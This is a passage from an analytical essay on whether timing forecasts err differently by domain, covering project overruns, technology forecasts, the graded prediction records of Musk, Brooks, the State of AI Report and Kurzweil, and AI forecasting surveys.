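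Even if missing data makes every average too low, it may bias some types of project more than others, which makes them harder to compare. Neither side discusses the problem in these terms. A badly delayed substation may leave no public record, unlike a badly delayed nuclear plant, which is in the news for years. Greig and colleagues point out that developers don't have to disclose how far they missed their estimates. They also note that their own data covers only projects that were financed and finished. This leaves out abandoned projects, and some types of project may be abandoned more often than others.

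Some of these dates may also have been set to win approval rather than to predict completion, since Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame overruns on political bias as well as optimism. If the pressure to promise an early date is greater for a dam than for a solar farm, part of the difference in their overruns comes from less honest dates for dams. The dam record would then be a good guide to correcting promoters' dates, but not those of an outside analyst with nothing to gain.

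### Do longer projects run later?

If long projects slip by a larger factor than short ones, a type of project could look unusually late only because its projects are long. Ansar and colleagues give enough detail to check this for dams. The dams' schedules averaged 73 months as planned and 103 months in practice.

Whether longer projects have larger overruns depends on whether the grader uses actual or planned length. Dams that took longer to build had larger schedule overruns (a correlation of 0.43), but dams that were planned to take longer had slightly smaller ones (−0.23). Jørgensen and colleagues found the same reversal for project costs, and the positive correlation for dams is probably an artefact for the same reason.

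Only the planned length is known when someone needs to correct an estimate. If planned and actual lengths both have roughly bell-shaped distributions on a log scale, the published figures imply a slope of about 0.9 in the regression from the previous section. Doubling the planned length would therefore lower R by about 8%. Random error in the planners' estimates would also produce a slope just below 1, so there is little sign that dams that take longer to build are inherently easier or harder to schedule. A constant multiplier looks reasonable for dams with different planned lengths, at least before controlling for anything else.

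Cost overruns, by contrast, tend to grow with project length. Ansar and colleagues estimated in a regression that each additional year of planned construction raised the cost overrun by about 5 to 6%. They interpret this as evidence that planners' skill declines as they look further ahead, since there is more time for unexpected geological problems and changes in prices and exchange rates. In public-sector IT, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl found in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* that cost overruns depended strongly on the length of the implementation phase.

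Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* summarises a study by Sovacool and colleagues that tested whether longer construction went with larger cost overruns in several kinds of electricity project. The link was much stronger for transmission lines, dams and nuclear plants than for wind farms and fossil fuel plants. A regression that assumes project length has the same effect in every domain could therefore be wrong, and the grader may need a separate slope for each domain.

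### Forecasts of new technology

A project's planners can influence when it finishes, but people who predict when a technology will exist usually have no influence over the date. Researchers who grade these predictions have mostly recorded whether they came true, not how late the technology was.

In Albright's review of the 1967 forecasts by Kahn and Wiener, the forecasts about computers and communication were much more accurate than those in any other field. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computers and communication equipment were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

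Kott and Perconti looked for the same pattern in military technology. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a formal report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements on subjects they knew, and each statement had between four and ten graders. A technology counted as available if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving more weight to the best-informed graders and to published evidence.

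| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

They then combined the top three categories as "informational" technologies (38 statements, average 0.87) and the bottom four as "physical" ones (43 statements, average 0.65). The difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.0044 if a score of exactly one half counts as success and 0.035 if it doesn't.

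Whether this is convincing depends on when they chose the grouping. Their informational group contains the three highest-scoring categories of the seven. If they chose it after seeing the scores, a gap was almost guaranteed. But Albright's finding had already suggested this division. There are 35 ways to pick three categories out of seven, so a grouping fixed in advance would have a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of containing the top three by luck. That is fairly good evidence by itself.

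However, the statements were not independent. The weakest category includes a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. It also includes a forecast of an electromagnetic gun on a gunship, and another that electromagnetic guns would not be available. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely right, so part of the category's low score reflects disagreement between the forecasters. This matters because the category has only nine statements.

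The rule for success also favours fields that progressed faster than expected, because it counted early arrivals as full successes. The scores are consistent with forecasters having been too pessimistic about sensors and accurate about vehicles, which would call for a multiplier below 1 for sensors. They are also consistent with forecasters having been accurate about sensors and too optimistic about vehicles, which would call for a multiplier above 1 for vehicles.

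### Different rules give different scores

Kott and Perconti's overall average was 0.76. They contrast this with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts, but that figure comes from a stricter rule, which counts a forecast as correct only if its timing error is at most 30% of the predicted lead time. Under this rule, a 1995 forecast that a technology will exist by 2020 succeeds if the technology arrives between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

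| Technology arrives in | Kott and Perconti's rule | Fye and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | True | Failed |
| 2016 | True | Successful |
| 2024 | Not yet true | Successful |

The studies also define a technology's arrival differently. Kott and Perconti required a working system, while the TechCast project, whose ten-year forecasts appeared in the second section, predicts when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. A working prototype can exist decades before adoption reaches that level. If one field's forecasts are mostly about prototypes and another's about adoption, the second field will seem to run late even if its technology progresses at the same speed.

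Fye and colleagues found that forecast events were as likely to come early as late, and Mullins found the same balance in a later collection. In construction, by contrast, 80% of dams and 93% of nuclear plants finished late. A multiplier applied to all technology forecasts would make about half of the wrong ones less accurate.

Errors might still run in opposite directions in different fields, with computers arriving early and energy technologies late, for example, and balance out overall. The better results for computers and robotics could mean less scatter, less bias or both. Fye and colleagues also found that expert forecasts had the largest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A field where most forecasts come from experts could therefore score well on whether events happened and badly on when.

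In a Delphi survey, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Kott and Perconti describe an evaluation by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of one such survey, which covered 18 scenarios for mental health care drawn up in 1981. The panel predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The survey covers only one field, and the figures don't include when the scenarios happened, so we can't use them to tell whether experts' dates are worse in some fields than in others.

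### Cost forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond avoid most of these grading problems by using yearly costs, which leave little room for interpretation. As described in the previous section, the sizes of their forecast errors were consistent with a single distribution after scaling. The scaling shows which differences between fields remain.

In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast on the log scale is

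yearly fluctuation × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *t* comes from future shocks and the *t*²/*m* from having misjudged the trend. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the square root is √30, or about 5.5. The typical error is therefore 5.5 times the technology's yearly fluctuation, whether the technology is a transistor or a chemical.

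This formula gives errors in cost. Dividing each technology's error by its yearly rate of progress gives a rough error in time, and the technologies rank in a different order by this measure.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly fluctuation | Typical cost error, ten years ahead | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 24% | Factor of 3.7 | 3 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 15% | Factor of 2.3 | 8 |
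| Magnesium | 4% | 9% | Factor of 1.6 | 12 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 2% | Factor of 1.1 | 5 |

Transistors have by far the largest cost errors and the smallest timing errors. Their costs fluctuate a lot, but they fall so fast that even a large error amounts to only a few years of progress. This supports Albright's explanation for the success of computer forecasts. The real errors would be about 1.4 times those in the table, because a good or bad year for a technology tends to be followed by another like it. The simple formula ignores this tendency, and Farmer and Lafond had to account for it to match the data.

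These differences between technologies are in how widely the forecast errors scatter, so they don't justify separate multipliers. For forecasts up to eleven years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to be faster or slower than the trend. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but fewer technologies had enough data to test.

The result applies only to technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals, so the result is better supported for industrial materials than for computers or energy. The forecasts were also calculated from past data, so this method would not show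 whether people extend the same trends too optimistically in fields they find exciting.

### Which differences hold up

The evidence for these differences varies a great deal.

| Difference | How it was tested | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants later than dams; roads, transmission lines and solar farms less late | Significant in separate tests against dams | Missing records, design stage at approval, pressure to win approval |
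| Other pairs of project types, such as rail and roads | Averages only | The same, plus chance |
| IT projects less late than dams | Averages from separate studies | Different definitions of the original estimate |
| South Asian dams later than the rest | Significant | Size, financing and other features of the projects |
| Computer forecasts better than others made in 1967 | Success rates only | Chance, given nine fields, and steadier trends |
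| Informational military technology better than physical | Significant | Choice of groups, overlapping statements, early arrivals counted as successes |
| Computer and robotics forecasts better in Fye and colleagues | No significant effect of technology area | Chance |
| Size of cost-forecast errors in 53 technologies | Consistent with one distribution after scaling | Stalled technologies left out |

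Lead time is unlikely to explain why nuclear plants overrun their schedules by a larger factor than solar farms. If every project ran late by the same amount of time, solar farms would have the larger factor, because they are much quicker to build. Lead time could explain the gap only if long projects slipped by a larger factor than short ones, but among dams, long projects slip by a slightly smaller factor.

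Lead time could matter more for the technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts with longer lead times succeeded less often, so a field with more of them would have a lower success rate for that reason alone. This is less of a concern for Kott and Perconti's comparison, because all of its forecasts had lead times of roughly 20 to 30 years.

A multiplier requires both the direction and the size of the delay in each domain, and the project data is the only evidence here that gives both. But different people planned the nuclear plants and the solar farms, under different pressures, so the data can't show whether one person forecasting both would underestimate timelines more for nuclear power than for solar, or by how much.

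## What can the record of a single forecaster show?

The project data compares different planners in different industries. To find out whether one person's errors differ by domain, a grader needs many forecasts by that person in each domain, about separate events, judged by the same standard. Elon Musk, Rodney Brooks, the State of AI Report and Ray Kurzweil have each made enough dated predictions that someone has counted them. These records differ in how many of the predictions are independent and in who graded them.

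### Elon Musk's 602 goals

In 2026, Grind, Ewing and two other New York Times reporters counted the goals Musk had announced for his companies, which include the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. They found in *NYT Analysis* that he had met only a fraction of them by the dates he gave. According to NDTV, they reviewed more than 69,000 social media posts and public comments from the previous 15 years and identified 602 business goals with a future deadline.

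| Outcome | Share of goals | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% | 114 |
| Met late or never met | 35% | 211 |
| Too vague to check, or no public update | 33% | 199 |
| Not due yet | 13% | 78 |

The 19% is a share of all the goals, including those that nobody could grade. Of the roughly 325 that were due and could be checked, Musk met 35% on time. The reporters grouped late goals with failed ones, so these figures can't show the typical ratio of actual to predicted time.

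Musk seems to do better at SpaceX. The Daily Beast reports that he met about 32% of roughly 150 SpaceX goals within a year of the target date, while 19% were more than a year late or never met. The other half could not be graded, and excluding them gives a success rate of 63%. But this is a looser standard than being on time, because it counts goals met up to a year late. If 21 of the 48 successful SpaceX goals were late, the company's on-time rate would be 35%, the same as for all the goals.

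News reports also say that Musk's record has got worse. He met nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 and fewer than half of those he set in 2020. However, Bug.hr's *Elon Musk* lists only 13 goals for 2015 and 27 for 2020. If he met 9 of the 13 and 13 of the 27, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain the drop. FlowingData (2026) notes that the number of goals he meets each year has changed little in the past five years, while the number he announces has grown. Repeating unmet goals could produce this pattern, since each new date can add another failure. More than 60 of the 602 goals are about self-driving cars and robotaxis, and 19 of his statements are about Mars.

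### Factories, cars and self-driving

A table by Hudson Labs (2026), an investment research company, includes the outcome dates needed to calculate ratios. It lists 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla from February 2019 to May 2026, and grades them as of 16 July 2026. The first 47, made through January 2022, have all had more than four years to come true. Of these, eight came true by their deadlines and 36 did not. Hudson Labs could not settle one, and two are not due until around 2030.

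That is a success rate of 18%, but some of the failures were tiny. Musk said Tesla would comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and it delivered 499,550. The ratios for factories and new cars look much better than the success rate. The table below includes every event of this kind among the 47 predictions for which Musk gave a date, using only the first date he gave for each. It leaves out predictions of sales, prices and specifications.

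| Event | Predicted lead (days) | Actual lead (days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Y production begins | 335 | 98 | 0.29 |
| Tesla announces its European factory site | 160 | 111 | 0.69 |
| Tesla announces its next US factory site | 91 | 84 | 0.92 |
| Shanghai factory produces in volume | 160 | 160 or less | 1.00 or less |
| Berlin factory opens | 891 | 972 | 1.09 |
| Texas factory delivers cars | 436 | 533 | 1.22 |
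| Model S Plaid arrives | 337 | 498 | 1.48 |
| Cybertruck arrives | 771 | 1,470 | 1.91 |
| A $25,000 self-driving car arrives | 1,095 | Open after 2,123 | At least 1.94 |

The median is 1.09, and the outcome of the open prediction can't change it. The geometric mean of the eight finished events is 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.5. On average, Musk was roughly on time with factories and cars, though his individual dates were not very accurate. Some of these figures depend on how his wording is interpreted. He said Model Y production would begin "by summer 2020", which Hudson Labs takes to mean by late September. If he meant by the start of summer, the ratio for the Model Y is 0.41.

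Ten other entries predict that Teslas will drive themselves. Nine have no outcome date. The tenth is a prediction that robotaxis could operate in some markets in 2021. Hudson Labs counts it as fulfilled in June 2025, when Tesla began a small paid service in Austin with a safety monitor in the front seat. Its ratio is 3.1.

All ten self-driving predictions have ratios above 3, while the eight finished factory and car events all have ratios below 2. This would be overwhelming evidence that Musk is worse at forecasting self-driving if the ten predictions were independent, but they are mostly the same promise with new dates. According to the *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*, he promised in April 2017 that a coast-to-coast drive without human control would happen by the end of that year. In February 2018 he promised it within six months, and he promised it again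 in May 2019.

Repeating a promise also raises the ratio. Musk gave three dates for Tesla's Battery Day, a presentation for investors that took place in September 2020. The ratio is 1.5 for his April 2019 forecast, 1.7 for July 2019 and 2.6 for January 2020. The effect is much larger for self-driving. In February 2019, Musk said the software would be "feature-complete" that year, and in January 2020 he said it would take a couple of months. If "feature-complete" means driving without supervision, as Hudson Labs assumes, the ratio is already at least 8.6 for the 2019 forecast and at least 38 for the 2020 one.

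Bug.hr traces his first date for full autonomy to 2016, when he estimated about three years. Around ten years have passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 3.3. This treats self-driving as one open event, compared with nine events about factories and cars. With only ten ways to assign the self-driving label, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 10%. A test that assumes normally distributed errors, with the same scatter as the eight finished events, gives a p-value of about 8%. Starting from the February 2019 forecast instead would lower it to about 1%, but would ignore the earlier promises.

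The comparison also depends on which forecasts count as self-driving. Musk said on 12 October 2020 that Tesla would release a limited test version of its self-driving software on 20 October, and it did. A subscription to the software had a ratio of 1.8. If these launches count, the self-driving domain has three events, and two of them look much like the factories and cars. The $25,000 car is in the other group, but it was also supposed to drive itself. Perhaps Musk's dates are worse for technology that nobody has built yet than for products Tesla knows how to make, but testing this would take several separate inventions, and self-driving is only one.

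### Were they forecasts?

Some of Musk's supporters think his dates shouldn't be read literally. Pierre Ferragu, an analyst who has long been optimistic about Tesla, told Business Insider that critics see a "shot for the moon" and conclude that Tesla missed, when they should conclude that it has started. On this view, the dates are targets, and missing them doesn't indicate a forecasting error.

Musk has often described his timelines as forecasts, though. In 2019 he told investors that he was "very confident predicting" robotaxis for the following year, CNN (2019) reports. At the same event he acknowledged that he was sometimes late but said that he gets it done. Only four of the 47 predictions in the Hudson Labs table say that Tesla "aimed" or "hoped" to do something, although these are summaries, not his exact words.

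Musk also has a financial reason to give early dates. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) attributes Tesla's record market value almost entirely to his promises about the future, while its car business declines. Musk said the company would have at least 500 robotaxis in the Austin area by the end of 2025. In June 2026 it had 59 across three Texas cities. Investors have much less to gain from a factory date, so Musk may have less reason to make it optimistic. In that case, the difference between the two topics would come from his incentive to give early dates.

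### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

Brooks made his predictions of 1 January 2018 partly in response to claims by people like Musk. He sorted them in advance into three domains: self-driving cars (along with electric and flying ones), robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He has also kept the original wording, which avoids many of the problems with Musk's record, but he grades the predictions himself.

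Brooks's predictions take three forms: "by" a year, "no earlier than" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. In mid-2026 he settled seven more dates, some of them 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Domain | Dates settled | "No earlier than" | "By" | Other | Still open | His verdicts in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
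| Cars | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 right |
| Robotics and AI | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 right |
| Human spaceflight | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 right, 1 too optimistic |

His one wrong prediction was that suborbital tourist flights would take off more than once a week by 2026. Virgin Galactic had stopped flying while it built new vehicles, and Blue Origin paused its flights in January 2026 to work on landing astronauts on the Moon.

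The table can't show whether Brooks is better at forecasting cars than spaceflight, because he made different kinds of prediction about them. All ten settled dates for cars are "no earlier than" dates, which could only have been too pessimistic, while spaceflight has four "by" dates, which could only have been too optimistic. If technology generally arrives later than people expect, Brooks will look right about cars and too optimistic about spaceflight, even if his judgment is the same in both.

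A "no earlier than" prediction can also be correct when the forecaster expected the event much too soon. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was less than 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the prediction as correct, though he admits that 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic". He now thinks he was caught up in the hype when he chose his two dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, but because he wrote "no earlier than", he will probably be able to mark both predictions as not wrong.

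In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

A few predictions have both an earliest and a latest date, so they can be wrong in either direction. Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models were generally accepted as the next big thing in 2023. Brooks counts them as fulfilling his prediction and says he was lucky with the date. There are only five such predictions across the three domains, too few to compare the domains.

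The settled dates are not independent either. Of the ten for cars, four are about driverless taxis at different scales and two are about dedicated motorway lanes, so the ten dates cover about six separate developments.

### What counts as self-driving?

One of Brooks's predictions shows how much the grading can matter. He said that a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in a major US city before 2032. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, was carrying passengers in five major cities in 2025. The prediction still stands if Waymo's service doesn't count. If it does, the event took at most eight years when Brooks had expected at least fourteen, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is no more than 0.57, a large pessimistic error.

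Brooks argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that drove with no human control, and that Waymo's cars don't meet this definition. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and paid helpers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. For cases like this, Brooks has added a category called "hemming and hawing", which covers achievements that look like things he predicted would take much longer but are not what people had been promised.

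In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion started by calvinfo, a reader called bhelkey accused the forecaster of "rules lawyering". Bhelkey argued that Waymo's cars ought to qualify as self-driving because they drove about 10,000 miles per human takeover in 2024. Another commenter replied that this figure leaves out remote assistance, and that companies keep the frequency of that assistance secret. Bhelkey then found a report that cars from Cruise, a former competitor, had needed human help about every five miles, and agreed that a car needing help every few minutes would not count. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often Waymo's cars need remote help, which Waymo doesn't publish.

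Brooks is harder to defend on Bhelkey's other example. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around a cluttered American home. He excluded small four-legged robots on the grounds that they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful, but his original prediction didn't mention safety or usefulness. One defender said that these robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it. That is a better reason, because the original wording included navigation, but Brooks didn't give it.

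He doesn't always choose the stricter reading. When he settled his prediction that 50 big US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he accepted services with remote operators, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong. Waymo was planning to reach ten cities in 2026, so the looser definition made no difference. His definition of self-driving was also reasonable in 2018. But he added "hemming and hawing" seven years later, when he could already see which predictions it would help. This addition affects cars more than spaceflight, where it is usually obvious whether a rocket has reached orbit, so it could create a difference between the domains.

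### The State of AI Report's topics

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. By its 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

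It also gives scores by topic for 57 of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024.

| Topic | Score | Hits | Partials | Misses | Total graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Media | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
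| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The report concludes that its authors are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. This seems plausible because the scores range from 38% to 75%, but they are based on few predictions. Geopolitics had one hit in four predictions, so its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

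Randomly shuffling the topic labels produces differences between topics at least as large as the real ones roughly 80% of the time, so the real topics are more alike than chance would usually make them. Even at the extremes, the difference isn't significant: industry had seven hits in ten, and geopolitics and investment together had two in eight, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. Comparing the three weakest topics with the other six gives a p-value of about 0.05, but of the 84 ways to choose three topics out of nine, this one makes the gap look largest.

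The claim about governments also depends on separating geopolitics from policy, which scored 67%. The two topics together scored 55%, close to the table's overall average of 60%.

The forecasters admit that grading their own predictions involves judgment, and they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can disagree. Generous grading would matter most for the partials, which made up half of the ten predictions from 2025, compared with 8 of the 59 earlier ones. The 2025 score is 20% if partials count as misses, 45% if they count as half, and 70% if they count as hits.

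Like other hit rates, these scores can't provide a multiplier. The authors say their misses had more to do with timing than direction. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls, which would make the ratio about 4 at most. If the scorecard recorded when each missed event happened, a grader could calculate a ratio for each topic.

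### Ray Kurzweil's two scores

Differences between graders can be much larger than any of these differences between topics. Kurzweil's claim of 86% accuracy comes from counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. An error of a year or two gives a ratio of at most 1.2 for a ten-year forecast, but up to 3 for a one-year forecast.

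Luu's figure of 7% is for a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which may not cover the same 147. If it doesn't, some of the gap comes from the choice of predictions. But applied to the same 147, the two rates would give about 127 correct predictions by one standard and about 10 by the other. A difference that large must come mostly from how lenient each grader was.

Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, so Luu does not grade everyone harshly. However, Luu chose these two from memory as people with good records, and Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions by taking the other side of other people's bad bets. The futurists came from a Wikipedia list, which is a fairer way to choose, and those with enough clear predictions to score got between 3% and 10%.

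Luu attributes many of Kurzweil's failed predictions to a common cause, the assumption that growth will be exponential, or faster, in almost every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. According to Luu, the real annual gain was about 0.2 years in the US and 0.3 worldwide. In 2016 Kurzweil gave 2029 as the new date. Even if that turns out to be right, his 2001 forecast will have taken 28 years instead of ten, a ratio of 2.8.

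He applied the same assumption to computers, medicine and economic growth, so his errors in these fields are not independent. If the assumption is wrong, all his forecasts may be too early, and a grader could easily mistake that one error for separate errors in each field.

A strict grader can still compare domains fairly. If Luu had graded all of Kurzweil's predictions equally strictly, the domains with the best scores would probably still be the ones where Kurzweil did best. The comparison fails when the standard changes with the subject, for example because the grader knows more about computers than medicine, or because one field has vaguer predictions. Having two people grade the same predictions in every domain would show whether this is happening, because they would disagree more in some domains than in others.

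## Have forecasts about AI been too early or too late, and on which questions?

Recent forecasts about AI have missed in both directions, sometimes in the same survey. In late 2024, the newsletter publisher AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people on how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results.

AI Digest recruited most of these forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

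| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
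| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 | 6.6 |

The last two columns show each result converted into time, assuming equal gains every month or, for revenue, equal percentage growth. The conversion is rough because benchmark scores jump when a company releases a better model. For example, FrontierMath's top score went from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model, soon after many people had filled in the survey.

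For the five benchmarks, the geometric mean of R is 0.87, so scores rose slightly sooner than forecast. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 1.3, which is too narrow because it treats the benchmarks as independent, and Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores tend to rise together. The survey therefore gives no good reason to shift this group's benchmark forecasts earlier or later.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen forecasters who explained their answers. Some expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group misjudged what companies would report, which is a different mistake from misjudging the technology.

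SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. The size of the error depends on the starting score. AI Digest first gave forecasters a score of 55% and updated it several weeks later to 71.7%, o3's score. R is 1.3 with the first score and 1.8 with the second. The forecast of 88% was also very ambitious, since all the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved only 87% of the problems.

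AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The chance of that was 12% if the forecasts were right and the ratings independent, so it is weak evidence that the forecasters expected the changes too late. Epoch AI thinks they particularly underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert build a biological weapon.

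### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For the three companies together, it grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion in 2025, a factor of 4.75. At a steady percentage rate, it would have reached the forecast level of $16 billion after

ln(16 / 6.4) / ln(30.4 / 6.4) = 0.92 / 1.56 = 0.59 years

or about seven months. Forecasters expected this to take twelve months, so R is 0.59.

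Some of this error came from the survey itself. AI Digest told forecasters that the companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024 instead of December. The median forecast was 3.4 times that number. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and an R of 0.79, so the wrong starting figure accounts for about half of the error on the log scale. Multiplying the group's next revenue forecast by 0.59 would partly correct for a mistake that AI Digest may already have fixed.

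Epoch AI attributes the error more to underestimating growth than to starting from the wrong figure. Many forecasters wrote that revenue would double or triple, but tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Some may also have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be much lower than annualised revenue. This probably wasn't the main cause, since nine of the 33 who explained their forecasts clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the full year.

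Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made a similar mistake. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says she predicted revenue of about $17 billion, which gives an R of 0.63 from the corrected base, so her revenue forecast was too late. She also overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, so most of her benchmark forecasts were too early.

Cotra points out that this is the reverse of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. She felt she had made that mistake in earlier years, although she hadn't recorded clear predictions. If she had corrected for it in December 2024 by expecting higher benchmark scores and lower revenue, both sets of forecasts would have been worse.

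### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including those from AI. Some were superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and others were experts in the subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

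Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
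| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result came at about the 2nd percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 9th percentile of the experts'. These are large errors, but calculating R would also require the median dates.

Forecasts about climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

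The same superforecasters answered questions about both AI and climate technology, which makes their results especially useful for testing whether errors differ by domain. They were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology, so applying the same multiplier to both would have made one set of forecasts worse. But the evidence is thin. It covers only a few questions in each field, the AI benchmarks are related to one another, and the Institute highlighted these results because they were surprising.

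The AI experts and the climate technology experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Optimism about their own fields could explain both results, even if the AI experts were no better at forecasting.

The tournament's questions about nuclear weapons and bioweapons are less useful for measuring timing errors, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Giving such an event a low probability was reasonable, but the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show whether the forecaster would have dated it too early or too late.

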